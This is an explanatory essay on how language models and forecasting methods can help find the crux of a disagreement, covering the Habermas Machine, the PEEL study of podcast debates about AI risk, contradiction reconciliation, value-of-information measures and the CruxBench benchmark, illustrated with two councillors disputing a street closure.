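Tessler and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, to write statements that a whole group would endorse, rather than to find claims that divide it. Group members write down their opinions, one language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how strongly people would endorse them. The members then criticise a draft, and the system revises it.

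The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. Participants also rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after using the system, but not after simply sharing their opinions. The system was a fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a language model much older than those of late 2026.

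According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI tools for deliberation, the system included criticisms from minorities in its revised statements and didn't just side with the majority. But its goal was to maximise approval, which can reward leaving the crux out. Marsh and Doyle could both endorse "We want a thriving street, and the council should watch the shops' takings closely". That may be a good basis for working together, but it leaves out who spends the money.

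*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes a broader version of this objection from Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. On Volpe's reading, Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher whose work inspired the system, saw consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion and not as its goal.

A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), allows for a different kind of common ground, in which a group could endorse a statement of where it agrees and disagrees, then use it as the agenda for its next meeting. Such a statement would suit Marsh and Doyle well if it named the drivers' share of the takings. Their endorsement would show that the statement described their disagreement fairly, but not that either forecast depended on the drivers' share.

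*Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, which uses votes to group opinions and show how people divide. Habermolt itself has AI representatives deliberate for people, because people have limited time to read, write and return as a discussion develops. This could let many more people take part. But Doyle's representative might have to guess whether a new fact would change his forecast, and a wrong guess would produce a false crux.

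### What a good summary score leaves open

Two summaries of the council meeting could each cover nine of the speakers' ten points, giving both a coverage of 0.9. If one leaves out the butcher's complaint about delivery hours and the other leaves out Doyle's claim that drivers spend the most, only the first contains the crux. High coverage only makes it more likely that the crux is somewhere in a summary.

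Cunningham and colleagues' scores come closer to what a crux-finder needs, because they account for how arguments bear on a proposal. But they compare only the strength of each proposal, and the researchers leave matching individual arguments to future work. A summary could therefore replace Doyle's argument about drivers with an equally strong one about deliveries and keep a perfect score.

A more direct test, which none of these studies ran, would be to give some readers the transcript and others the summary, ask both groups to identify the crux, and compare their answers with what Marsh and Doyle say would change their minds.

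## Comparing two arguments to find the premise that divides them

Even with good summaries of what Marsh and Doyle said, the council would still have two separate arguments. To find the crux, someone has to compare the arguments, find the premises that conflict, and work out which conflict keeps the dispute going. Language models can do this for thousands of pairs of arguments, even when the speakers have never met, but it is harder to tell whether they pick the right conflict.

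### Five kinds of premise

It helps to know what kind of premise the two sides disagree about. In their study of podcast interviews about AI, Koçak and colleagues distinguish five kinds, which call for different remedies. Here are examples from the shopping street:

| Kind | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Drivers bring in most of the money. | Collecting data, such as a survey at the till |
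| Forecast | The new tram stop will bring in 2,000 shoppers a week. | Waiting, and revising the forecast as evidence arrives |
| Causal | Drivers who can't park will shop elsewhere. | Research or a test, such as a month's trial closure |
| Definitional | "Shop revenue" includes the takings of new cafés. | Agreeing on what the words mean |
| Evaluative | Cleaner air is worth a small loss of trade. | Bargaining, or making the case in terms of the other side's values |

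Misidentifying the crux wastes effort. A survey can't settle how much trade the councillors should give up for clean air. But if they disagree about who spends the money, they could find out by surveying customers at the till for a fortnight. If they miss this, they may instead compromise by closing the street every other day.

People seem to have some sense of what divides two arguments. Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023), in *Decoding cultural conflicts*, gave readers short stories about two managers who disagree over a proposal, and asked what might help the managers agree. Readers brought up research and statistics only when the managers disagreed purely about what the proposal would do. They brought up mediation in every case except a purely moral dispute.

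The researchers also expected readers to think moral disputes were harder to settle than causal ones, but the evidence is mixed. In their last experiment, with 475 people, readers rated how likely the managers were to agree on a five-point scale. A moral disagreement lowered the ratings by 0.87 points, a causal disagreement by 0.58, and both together by 1.68. But one earlier experiment found no difference, and in another, causal disagreements looked harder to settle.

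### Telling causes from values

The first of these experiments showed how hard the diagnosis can be. Ninety-five people read a short conversation about whether a company should open a nursery for its employees' children. In the causal version, Wilson says a nursery might reduce absenteeism, and Smith says it would expose the company to legal claims. In the moral version, Wilson says a nursery is the right thing for a company that calls itself a family, and Smith says it's unfair to spend company money on something that helps only some employees. Readers rated possible explanations of the disagreement from 1 to 5.

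Readers of the causal version rated causal disagreement at 4.08 on average and moral disagreement at 2.15. Readers of the moral version rated moral disagreement at 3.54 and causal disagreement almost as high, at 3.26. The high causal rating may be reasonable, because neither manager says what they think a nursery would achieve. In a later experiment, though, some readers were told that the managers agreed about a proposal's effects and differed only over whether it was a moral duty. They still rated causal disagreement at 2.70 for a nursery and 3.03 for a green technology, compared with 1.71 and 1.55 when the managers agreed about both effects and duty.

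Early language models showed the same tendency more strongly. Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2024), in *LLMs as mediators*, repeated the first experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models could reliably tell causal from moral disagreement, but when the dispute was moral, they rated the causal part higher than people did and the moral part lower. This tendency was strongest when GPT-4 rated concrete statements (for example, that the managers expected different consequences from a company nursery) rather than general ones about conflicting values. With either wording, GPT-3.5 did worse than both GPT-4 and people. These models are now years out of date, so the result doesn't show how well newer models do, but it is a reason to check them.

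*The Moralization Corpus* (2025) later found a weakness that could have a similar effect. When identifying moralising passages in several kinds of text, models relied heavily on surface cues, while people caught more of the subtle or implicit cases. Such a model would notice Wilson's "right thing to do" but might miss the moral point if Doyle said only that the butcher has been on the street for forty years. However, the test set had only twelve cases in which at least 80% of the human annotators decided one way and at least 80% of the model set-ups decided the other.

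### How PEEL compares two arguments

Koçak and colleagues built PEEL (Premise Extraction using an Ensemble of LLMs) to compare arguments. At each step, two "worker" models, DeepSeek and Claude, do the task independently. GPT-4.1, the "integrator", then checks both answers against the source and makes the final decision. The researchers chose GPT-4.1, the oldest of the three models, because it can take in longer texts.

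They applied PEEL to nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. For each guest, the models summarise what the guest said about AI's risks and effects on society, leaving out Fridman's remarks. The models then extract each of the guest's conclusions and its premises from the summary. They label every premise by kind, mark whether the guest stated it, and record which premises jointly support a conclusion.

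This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each. Guests were most likely to leave values unstated. The models marked 42.5% of evaluative premises as implicit, compared with 9% of factual premises and 5% of forecasts.

PEEL then takes one topic at a time and pairs each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. It compares the two arguments in three steps:

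1. The models judge whether one person could hold both conclusions. If so, the pair isn't a disagreement, and the comparison ends there.
2. They look for divergences, which are places where a premise or group of premises on one side is incompatible with one on the other. "This may happen" and "this may not happen" don't count, because both can be true. The models label each divergence by kind.
3. They sort the divergences into roots and derivatives, by imagining that the speakers have settled one and judging which others would then disappear.

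A root is only a candidate crux, because the third step compares divergences with each other and not with the conclusion. Suppose Marsh denied that vans will be unable to unload at midday. Settling who spends the money wouldn't settle whether vans can unload, so the disagreement over vans would count as a root. But it wouldn't be a crux, because Doyle has already said he would expect takings to fall even if the council solved the unloading problem.

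### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One of the pairs that Koçak and colleagues describe in full is between Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety. LeCun's conclusion is that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy's is that controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is effectively impossible in the long run because nobody can guarantee permanent safety. PEEL found seven divergences:

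| LeCun's premise | Yampolskiy's premise | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1\. Superintelligence will arrive gradually. | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves. | Forecast | Root |
| 2\. If some AI systems go rogue, good ones can fight them. | An existential catastrophe allows no second chance. | Causal | Root |
| 3\. Countermeasures have always followed new technologies. | An existential catastrophe allows no second chance. | Factual | Root |
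| 4\. Developers can add guardrails as systems get smarter. | Permanent safety needs software with no bugs for a century or more. | Causal | Derives from 1 |
| 5\. Developers can build in rules such as "obey humans". | Formal proofs of safety never reach complete certainty. | Factual | Derives from 1 |
| 6\. Making AI better also makes it more controllable. | An AI that modifies itself can store parts of its code elsewhere. | Causal | Derives from 1 |
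| 7\. AI is like the turbojet, which engineers made safe over decades. | Permanent control is like a perpetual motion machine. | Causal | Derives from 1 |

This usefully condenses two long interviews. It makes clear that the turbojet is an illustration and that much of LeCun's case rests on having time to correct mistakes. The researchers conclude that the disagreement comes down to three questions people could investigate, and that it is not about values, since both men treat human extinction as unacceptable.

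The root labels are less convincing. If Yampolskiy came to agree that superintelligence will arrive gradually, he could still say that keeping software free of bugs for a hundred years is impossible, because that problem depends on how long the system has to stay safe, not on how suddenly it appears. So divergence 4 and his conclusion might both remain. The first root may well be a crux for LeCun, whose guardrails take time to build, but not for Yampolskiy.

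The other two roots share a premise on Yampolskiy's side. If Yampolskiy and LeCun agreed about whether people could recover from a catastrophic AI failure, both divergences might disappear, so a human analyst might count them as one. LeCun also has three parallel arguments for his conclusion, and the premise about countermeasures is part of only one. If the other two are strong enough by themselves, he could give up that premise without changing his mind.

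The table may also leave out the question of how small a chance of extinction to tolerate. Engineers have made turbojets very safe, but nobody can guarantee that one will never fail. Someone could therefore accept that permanent safety can't be guaranteed and still call the risk manageable. Two people who both regard extinction as unacceptable can disagree about what chance of it to tolerate, and their answers depend at least partly on their values. PEEL extracted 23 premises from these two arguments and labelled none of them evaluative. LeCun and Yampolskiy might not accept this reading either, but a crux-finder should put candidates like it to them.

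### What divides three debates

Koçak and colleagues ran the same comparison on three topics: existential risk from AI, its effect on jobs, and its effect on human relationships.

| | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 9,182 | 2,358 | 1,030 |
| Pairs whose conclusions conflict | 7,526 (82%) | 869 (37%) | 265 (26%) |
| Divergences | 19,499 | 1,581 | 444 |
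| Root divergences | 12,761 | 1,187 | 361 |

The totals overstate the amount of evidence. The existential-risk pairs come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so one of LeCun's arguments may appear in dozens of comparisons. The researchers account for this in their margins of error by resampling conclusions rather than pairs.

In the debate about relationships, the optimists and pessimists often discuss different things. Three-quarters of the optimist-pessimist pairs didn't conflict. A crux-finder that assumed every optimist disagrees with every pessimist would have had to invent a crux for each of those pairs.

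To see what kinds of premise cause trouble, the researchers compared the root divergences with what the speakers talked about. If premises of every kind were equally likely to cause a disagreement, a pair whose premises are half factual should have roots that are about half factual. LeCun and Yampolskiy have twelve factual premises out of 23, or 52%, but only one of their three roots is factual. Averaged over all the pairs with at least one divergence, the percentages are:

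| Kind | Existential risk: roots | Existential risk: premises | Jobs: roots | Jobs: premises | Relationships: roots | Relationships: premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1 | 28.6 | 37.8 | 29.0 | 42.3 | 24.0 |
| Forecast | 25.7 | 10.7 | 47.8 | 18.9 | 10.7 | 12.1 |
| Factual | 19.0 | 38.6 | 7.5 | 33.8 | 6.9 | 34.2 |
| Evaluative | 11.1 | 16.6 | 6.7 | 15.8 | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Definitional | 4.0 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 10.4 | 4.1 |

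Speakers stated many facts but seldom disagreed about them. That makes sense if people choose facts they expect listeners to accept. In all three debates, speakers disagreed more often than expected about what causes what.

The debate about jobs is mainly about forecasts. The economist Paul Krugman and the investor Kai-Fu Lee, for example, disagree at root over whether AI is already displacing many workers, which people can measure, and whether it will in the future, which will become clear in time. Koçak and colleagues call this the most resolvable of the three debates. Some of its disputes involve values, such as the one between Altman and Dalio over what society owes people who are harmed by a beneficial change.

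Values and definitions matter more in the debate about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes an AI companion, says that 80% of its conversations make users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman worries about AI personas on dating apps because he prefers real human interaction. He doesn't dispute her figure in his argument, and PEEL labels all their divergences evaluative, so more data about users' moods probably wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

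This third debate is also the smallest, and its excess of evaluative roots (disagreements about values) could be due to chance. Their share was 4.0 percentage points higher than expected, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.8 points below the expected share to 17.2 above. The evidence for an excess of causal roots is stronger. Their share was 18.3 points higher than expected in this debate and 11.5 points higher in the one about existential risk, and both confidence intervals exclude zero.

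The models also grouped the causal stories on each side into 143 mechanisms. On existential risk, the most common pessimistic mechanism, with fourteen arguments from twelve speakers, is that a superintelligence will pursue goals that have no place for people. The most common optimistic one, with ten arguments, is that nobody has a credible near-term path to superintelligence. Koçak and colleagues then did by hand the part of the work that comes closest to naming a crux for a whole debate. They matched the two sides' mechanisms and wrote the thirteen questions that the debates depend on, such as whether engineers can design an AI's motives.

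### How far to trust the labels

The researchers had two doctoral students check the extraction step. Each read 30 of the summaries and wrote out the arguments in them, then reviewed what PEEL had extracted from the same summaries. In the November 2025 output, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. In the June 2026 output, neither had any reservation about 196 of 200 arguments, and neither found anything the models had made up.

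That is good evidence that PEEL can turn a summary into premises and conclusions. It is weaker evidence that PEEL can capture the arguments in the interviews themselves, because the students worked from summaries that the models had written. If a summary left out a guest's remark about values, nobody comparing the premises with the summary would notice. The students also knew which arguments were PEEL's, and accepting a reasonable list is easier than producing the same list independently. One student had recorded Andrew Ng's claim about inequality as a separate conclusion but accepted PEEL's treatment of it as a premise for another conclusion, a difference that could matter for finding the crux.

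Koçak and colleagues report no human check of the divergences, their kinds or the root labels. They do report how often the models agreed with each other:

| Measure | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models agree on whether the conclusions conflict | 86.4% | 75.7% | 73.1% |
| Both workers found the divergence | 74.2% | 69.3% | 70.9% |
| Both also traced it to the same premises | 59.9% | 57.1% | 55.1% |
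| The models agree on its kind, once they have found it | 84.6% | 82.9% | 87.2% |
| Both workers match the final root or derivative label | 72.5% | 80.0% | 86.5% |

In the existential-risk debate, at least one worker's label differed from the final root label more than a quarter of the time. About 65% of the divergences were roots. If the workers had assigned labels at random in that proportion, their labels would have differed from each other about 45% of the time, so they agreed clearly more often than chance, but their judgments were far from uniform. The workers also linked the same conflict to different premises fairly often. A mediator might therefore ask LeCun a different question depending on which worker's premises they used.

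Models can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Some comparisons also involve interviews recorded years apart. A guest who said in 2018 that AI systems could barely hold a conversation and a guest who said in 2026 that they do it well might both have been right. Koçak and colleagues tuned PEEL's prompts over many rounds by reading cases where the workers differed, and they say anyone who applies PEEL to another debate or other models would need to do the same.

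### Values that the models may have missed

GPT-4.1 makes the final decision at every step of PEEL, and its predecessor GPT-4 gave too much weight to causes when it diagnosed the moral dispute about the nursery. If GPT-4.1 has a similar bias, the debates about AI could look more causal than they are. Koçak and colleagues consider the related objection that speakers leave their values unstated, so a method that relies on text could count silence as agreement.

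They offer two defences. First, PEEL recovers implicit premises, many of them evaluative, and these can produce divergences, as in the debate about relationships. Second, the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration also found little moral conflict over existential risk, even though participants had eight weeks to bring up unstated values.

The second defence is stronger because it doesn't depend on a language model's reading, but it covers only existential risk and can't confirm a figure such as 40.1%. The first defence shows that the models find some unstated values, but not how many they miss, because it relies on the same models to find them. The comparison between LeCun and Yampolskiy lists no evaluative premise on either side, even though LeCun's word "manageable" implies some standard of acceptable risk.

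The models' root labels deserve particular suspicion. In the existential-risk debate, evaluative premises made up 16.6% of what speakers said and 16.1% of all divergences, so values caused disagreement roughly in proportion to how often they came up. The evaluative share fell to 11.1% only after the models had separated roots from derivatives. The causal share rose at the same step, from 36.9% to 40.1%. The other two debates show the same pattern, with the evaluative share falling from 8.6% to 6.7% for jobs and from 33.4% to 29.6% for relationships.

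The models may be right about this. People who think AI will kill everyone tend to think it bad for that reason, and if their forecast changed, their evaluation would too. But a lean towards causal explanations would also show up here, and no person has checked the labels. It would help to have people label a few hundred divergences, including many disputes about values, without seeing PEEL's answers.

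The contrast between the debates is more reliable than the percentages for each one. If the models undercounted values in every debate, all three evaluative shares would be too low, but that alone wouldn't explain why the share of evaluative roots is more than twice as high for relationships as for existential risk. The way claims are phrased could still distort the contrast. The historian Yuval Noah Harari says that AI systems designed to capture human intimacy are psychological and social weapons of mass destruction. PEEL contrasts this with Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's vision of embodied AIs joining meetings as team members, and labels the divergence factual. Harari's sentence is phrased as a factual claim, but calling something a weapon of mass destruction also condemns it.

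*TruthSplit* keeps a text's claim and premises fixed and has a language model evaluate them from the viewpoints of up to three worldviews, chosen from six profiles that include a libertarian, a communist and a religious conservative. Each profile lists core values, principles and definitions. For instance, the libertarian profile defines "freedom" as the absence of coercion, while the social democrat profile defines it as the ability to flourish. For a claim about universal basic income, the system can trace each worldview from its values through its beliefs to its conclusion and show where they diverge.

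This suits a classroom discussion of why people with the same data reach different conclusions. It doesn't suit Marsh and Doyle, because fixing the premises rules out a disagreement about who spends the money. The system might tell them that they represent the environment and commerce, when both want a street with clean air and busy shops. It also compares stock positions rather than what two particular people said. In a test of TruthSplit, 52 people rated how well they understood its explanations of disagreement at 4.07 out of 5 on average, but its developers leave checking whether those explanations are correct to future work.

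Even the profiles are open to dispute. Three philosophy students rated how important each of 16 dimensions was to each worldview, and their ratings correlated only moderately (0.33) with the scores built into the system. The students also differed from one another by at least five points on a ten-point scale in 39% of cases. A person could therefore disagree with the libertarian profile without disagreeing with any actual libertarian.

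### Claims that only seem to conflict

Marsh says that most customers come on foot or by bus, and Doyle says that most of the money comes from drivers. Both can be true, although they sound contradictory. If 30% of customers drive and each spends three times as much as other customers, drivers bring in 56% of the takings. If a system marked the two statements as a root divergence, it would lead the councillors to count customers, and the result might change neither forecast. A system that tried to reconcile the statements would reach the crux that the councillors found for themselves.

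PEEL has safeguards against false conflicts. For example, it found no clashing premises between Krugman and Ng, although the models had classified their conclusions as incompatible. Krugman argued only about how fast automation was eliminating jobs, while Ng argued about which problems deserve attention. But some of the divergences PEEL published also look reconcilable. Altman forecasts that AI will make society and individuals much richer, and Dalio says that automation widens gaps in wealth. Everyone could get richer while the gap grows, and one of Dalio's premises is that automation is beneficial on average. Zuckerberg concludes that holograms and digital objects will become as common as physical ones. Someone could believe that and also share Harari's fear of machines that exploit intimacy.

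*Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) directly tests whether models can reconcile statements that seem to contradict each other. In one example, Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day. Both can be true if her job includes fetching coffee for her colleagues.

The researchers took pairs of short statements that 100 people had already labeled. "Contradictory" was the most common of the three labels for every pair, but it was never unanimous. Thirteen models then wrote an explanation for each pair. A separate copy of one of them, Gemma-4-31B, judged the explanations for the 195 pairs that it also considered contradictory. To succeed, an explanation had to be consistent with the first statement and, together with it, make the second one likely.

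OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol did best, succeeding on 62.6% of pairs when it reasoned before answering and 62.1% when it didn't. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model in its family, succeeded on 16.4% with reasoning and 11.3% without. Models usually avoided contradicting the first statement but had more trouble explaining the second. None of the thirteen models is among the strongest of December 2026, so newer ones may do better.

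Doubling the length of an answer and its reasoning was associated with 44% lower odds of success, after adjusting for the model and for how many of the 100 people had seen a contradiction. That count measures difficulty only roughly, so the association may exist because some models wrote more about pairs that were hard to reconcile.

The success rates are uncertain because it is often unclear whether an explanation works. Two of the researchers independently judged 104 explanations and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.43. The judge model's agreement with each of them was slightly lower, at 0.37 and 0.39. On the 79 explanations where the researchers agreed, the model gave the same verdict 82% of the time.

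The test is also stricter than a mediator needs. "Cassie sometimes runs errands for her colleagues" shows that both statements could be true, but it doesn't make a daily coffee run likely, so it might fail the test. A model can show that Marsh and Doyle's statements are compatible by pointing out that drivers could spend more, without proving that they do.

A model can also reconcile claims that actually conflict. It could treat both councillors' forecasts as true by assuming that Marsh counts the new cafés and Doyle doesn't. That might have been right at the start of their argument, but they have since agreed to leave the cafés out. Anyone who accepted the model's explanation now would think the dispute was about words and cancel the survey at the till.

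## Choosing the question whose answer would move belief most

Comparing two arguments often leaves several possible cruxes, and the people who disagree may have time to look into only one. Marsh and Doyle could count how customers travel, or ask the delivery firms whether vans could come before the shops open. Before spending a fortnight on either, they would like to know which answer is likely to change their minds more.

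Forecasters use two measures to choose such a question. A question's value of information is how much one person can expect its answer to reduce their uncertainty about the main issue. Its value of discrimination is how much two people can expect the answer to narrow the gap between their beliefs.

Both measures need probabilities. Suppose the councillors give the ones below at the start of their dispute, before they realise that how much drivers spend matters more than how many drivers there are. Takings "hold" if they fall by no more than 5%.

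| | Marsh | Doyle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takings will hold | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| **Most customers come without a car** | 80% | 20% | |
| Takings will hold, if that's true | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Takings will hold, if it's false | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| **Deliveries can move to early morning** | 90% | 50% | |
| Takings will hold, if that's true | 81% | 35% | 46 points |
| Takings will hold, if it's false | 71% | 25% | 46 points |

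Each man's numbers are consistent. Marsh's 80%, for example, is the average of 90% and 40%, with four times as much weight on the 90% because he thinks the answer that leads to it is four times as likely as the other.

### Value of information

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If someone gives an event probability *p*, their entropy in bits is

> H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

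This is 1 bit at 50%, 0.72 at 80%, 0.08 at 99% and zero at certainty. A question's value of information is a person's entropy now minus the entropy they expect to have once they know the answer:

> H(*p*) − [*q* H(*p*₁) + (1 − *q*) H(*p*₀)]

Here *q* is the probability they give to a yes, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are what they would believe about the main issue after a yes and after a no.

Marsh starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty. If most customers come without a car, he moves to 90% and has 0.47 bits left. If they don't, he moves to 40% and has 0.97. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.57, so the question is worth about 0.15 bits to him. The same calculation for Doyle gives 0.13. They spent most of a meeting on the question about deliveries, which is worth less than 0.01 bits to either of them.

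The first question is also a crux for both men in the strict sense, because its answer could move Marsh down to 40% or Doyle up to 70%, in either case across the 50% line. No answer about deliveries would move either man across that line.

If Marsh ends up at 40%, he is less certain than before, but he has still learned something. So it can be more natural to score an answer by how far it moves a belief. The standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a move from *p* to *p*′ is

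> *p*′ log₂ (*p*′ / *p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂ ((1 − *p*′) / (1 − *p*))

A move by Marsh from 80% to 90% would score 0.05 bits, and a move from 80% to 40% would score 0.55 bits. The average of these scores, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, is again 0.15 bits. The two methods always agree on average, as long as the person's current belief equals the weighted average of their possible later beliefs.

By the same formula, a question about an unlikely event can be worth little even if the event would change the forecast a lot. If Marsh sees a 1% chance that a fire will destroy the biggest shop on the street, asking whether it will happen is worth only 0.02 bits to him, even though such a fire would cut his forecast from 80% to 5%.

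It also helps to compare a question with the best possible one, which is whether takings will hold. Learning the answer to that would remove all of Marsh's 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the question about customers is 21% as informative for him, and 14% as informative for Doyle. This percentage is easier to compare between people than the number of bits, because someone who is already nearly certain has few bits to lose. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the median participant's best question scored about 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

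### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative for two people without bringing their beliefs closer together. Suppose Marsh and Doyle both think there is an even chance that the new tram stop will open on time. If it does, their confidence in the disputed claim moves to 95% for Marsh and 45% for Doyle. If it doesn't, it moves to 65% and 15%. The answer gives Marsh an expected 0.11 bits of information and Doyle 0.08, but the gap between them stays at 50 points either way.

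Rosenberg and colleagues define a question's value of discrimination as the expected change in the gap between two people's beliefs once they learn the answer. They calculate it by subtracting the disagreement they expect after the answer is known from the present disagreement. They call the question a convergent crux if the result is positive and a divergent crux if it is negative. The answer to a divergent crux will probably widen the disagreement.

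The customer question has a value of discrimination of 30 percentage points, because either answer cuts the gap from 50 points to 20. The delivery question has a value of 4 points.

In these cases, both answers leave the same gap, so it doesn't matter how likely each one is. Usually it does matter, and the two people may also disagree about the probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Marsh's odds that deliveries can move are 9 to 1 and Doyle's are 1 to 1, so the geometric mean is 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

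They also measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They calculate how much forecasting accuracy Marsh would gain by adopting Doyle's probability if Doyle were right, and how much Doyle would gain by adopting Marsh's if Marsh were right, then add the two. On this scale, the question about customers removes 79% of the councillors' disagreement and the one about deliveries removes 16%. Measured in percentage points, the reductions are 60% and 8%, so the ranking is the same.

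For the tram stop, though, the choice of scale changes the result. The gap is constant in percentage points, but it grows by an expected 23% on the logarithmic scale, mainly because the difference between 95% and 45% is larger on that scale than the difference between 80% and 30%. Anyone who reports that a question is convergent should therefore say which scale they used.

Another sign of a good shared question is that each person expects the other to learn more from the answer than the other expects to. Marsh thinks most customers probably come without a car, and he can see that this would greatly surprise Doyle. By Marsh's odds, Doyle should expect to learn 0.40 bits, three times what Doyle himself expects. By Doyle's odds, Marsh should expect to learn 0.45 bits, while Marsh himself expects 0.15. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated this mismatch for their two groups and suggest that a large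 one is an opportunity for a bet.

### Asking people for the numbers

The arithmetic is easy, but small errors in the probabilities can change the result a great deal. People rarely state every probability, so researchers often ask for the main forecast, the chance of a yes and the forecast after a yes, then calculate the forecast after a no. Marsh's main forecast is 80%. He gives a 90% chance that deliveries can move and says he would be at 81% if they can. If he said 83% instead, his other answers would imply that he falls to 53% if they can't, and the question's value to him would be eight times as high. If he said 90%, his answers would contradict each other, because a 90% chance of being at 90% already comes to 81%, which is more than his main forecast.

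To find questions with a high value of information, the Forecasting Research Institute held hour-long interviews with 21 experts, most of whom worked on risks from AI, and three superforecasters (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then thought of events that could happen by about 2030, were at least 10% likely, and would raise that probability a lot. They picked the best one and said how much it would change their probability. They then assumed that event had happened and repeated the process for two later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event changes the probability of the final outcome by some factor. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions.

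Staff then turned the interviewees' suggestions into 75 questions precise enough to settle. One interviewee worried about AI taking away people's freedoms, so staff wrote a question with a list of thresholds. It would resolve as yes if, for example, AI systems in some country froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year, or stopped at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

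Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question, then about twenty minutes on each of a smaller set. They also rated ten AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, which the researchers had chosen mainly because many people had forecast them. Among questions that resolve in 2030, the average one from the interviews was nine times as informative as the average popular one (p = .025). For later dates it was eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The best question from the interviews, about AI causing many deaths and the world failing to respond well, scored 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

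The comparison somewhat favors the interviews. It included only 13 of the 75 questions, and McCaslin and colleagues picked nine of those because they did well in the quick first round, where the same eight superforecasters were among the judges. Nobody screened the popular questions for informativeness, and people may forecast on a question because they enjoy it. The researchers also included two questions chosen at random from the lower half of the interview set, which ranked 13th and 20th out of 23. The ninefold advantage therefore reflects both interviewing and screening. The screening had also dropped the question that later scored highest, which the researchers added back in a follow-up survey.

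With only eight raters, one person could also change a question's average a lot. The question about lost freedoms had the highest average of those resolving in 2030, partly because of one participant's strong opinion. For every question, at least one rater would learn little or nothing from the answer.

Another part of the screening suggests that other people's cruxes are hard to guess. The experts had little time, so five of the researchers' colleagues and collaborators, who knew the experts' views well, ranked the questions on their behalf. When eleven experts later rated some of the questions themselves, they didn't find the ones their stand-ins had chosen any more informative than the rest. This is weak evidence, because only four to six experts answered each question. But a model that has read only the minutes of one meeting knows much less about Marsh and Doyle than those colleagues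 knew about the experts.

McCaslin and colleagues also noticed that interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events when a more ordinary and probable event might have had a higher value of information. The 10% minimum was meant to prevent this. The researchers sometimes adjusted a question's threshold afterwards to make a "yes" more likely.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary raised a different problem. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if a serious AI "warning shot" came first, but such a shock might also push governments to act and reduce the danger. These views are compatible, since the experts may think a warning shot would mostly happen in a world where AI was already dangerous. In that case, hearing of one should make us more worried even if the response to it helps. A question's value of information measures how much we would learn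 about the main issue from its answer, not whether we should cause or prevent the event.

Finally, you can't simply add up the values of separate questions. If two questions always have the same answer, learning both is worth no more than learning one. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked the superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of answers to four of the top questions. This takes a lot of work even for four questions, which is why researchers have looked for a less laborious way to score cruxes.

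### Letting a market do the scoring

CruxBench scores cruxes by price moves on Polymarket, a prediction market, so Dai and colleagues didn't need anyone to state a conditional forecast. They used the prices as probability estimates, and on the benchmark's events these were much more accurate than the forecasts of the best model tested.

Dai and colleagues started with 108,101 markets and kept 293. They removed markets on topics such as sport, cryptocurrency and weather, as well as those with little trading or a nearly certain outcome. For each remaining market, they chose a period of up to 30 days that began after 1 September 2025. They gave a model the market's question and up to ten news articles from before the period. Without searching the web, the model had to write one yes-or-no question that would resolve during the period and be informative about the market's question. They told it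 not to repeat the market's question with an earlier deadline.

Afterwards, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched news reports to find the answer and when it became known, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked the timing. When people checked about 20 cruxes from each of the eight models tested, they agreed with the result 92.6% of the time. Dai and colleagues then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the answer became known with its average in the 24 hours after. A crux without a clear answer scored zero, so that a model couldn't gain by being vague.

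Dai and colleagues couldn't apply the value-of-information formula directly because it needs the price after both answers, and only one answer ever happens. If police arrest a suspect, nobody can observe what the price would have done without an arrest. So they scored each actual price move by its Kullback–Leibler divergence and averaged the scores across each model's cruxes. As with Marsh's two possible moves, that average estimates the value of information if prices don't drift predictably up or down, and the researchers checked that they didn't. Because the method relies on this average, it can be used to grade a model but not a single crux.

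| | Average score (bits) | 95% interval | Cruxes with a clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 | 95.2% |
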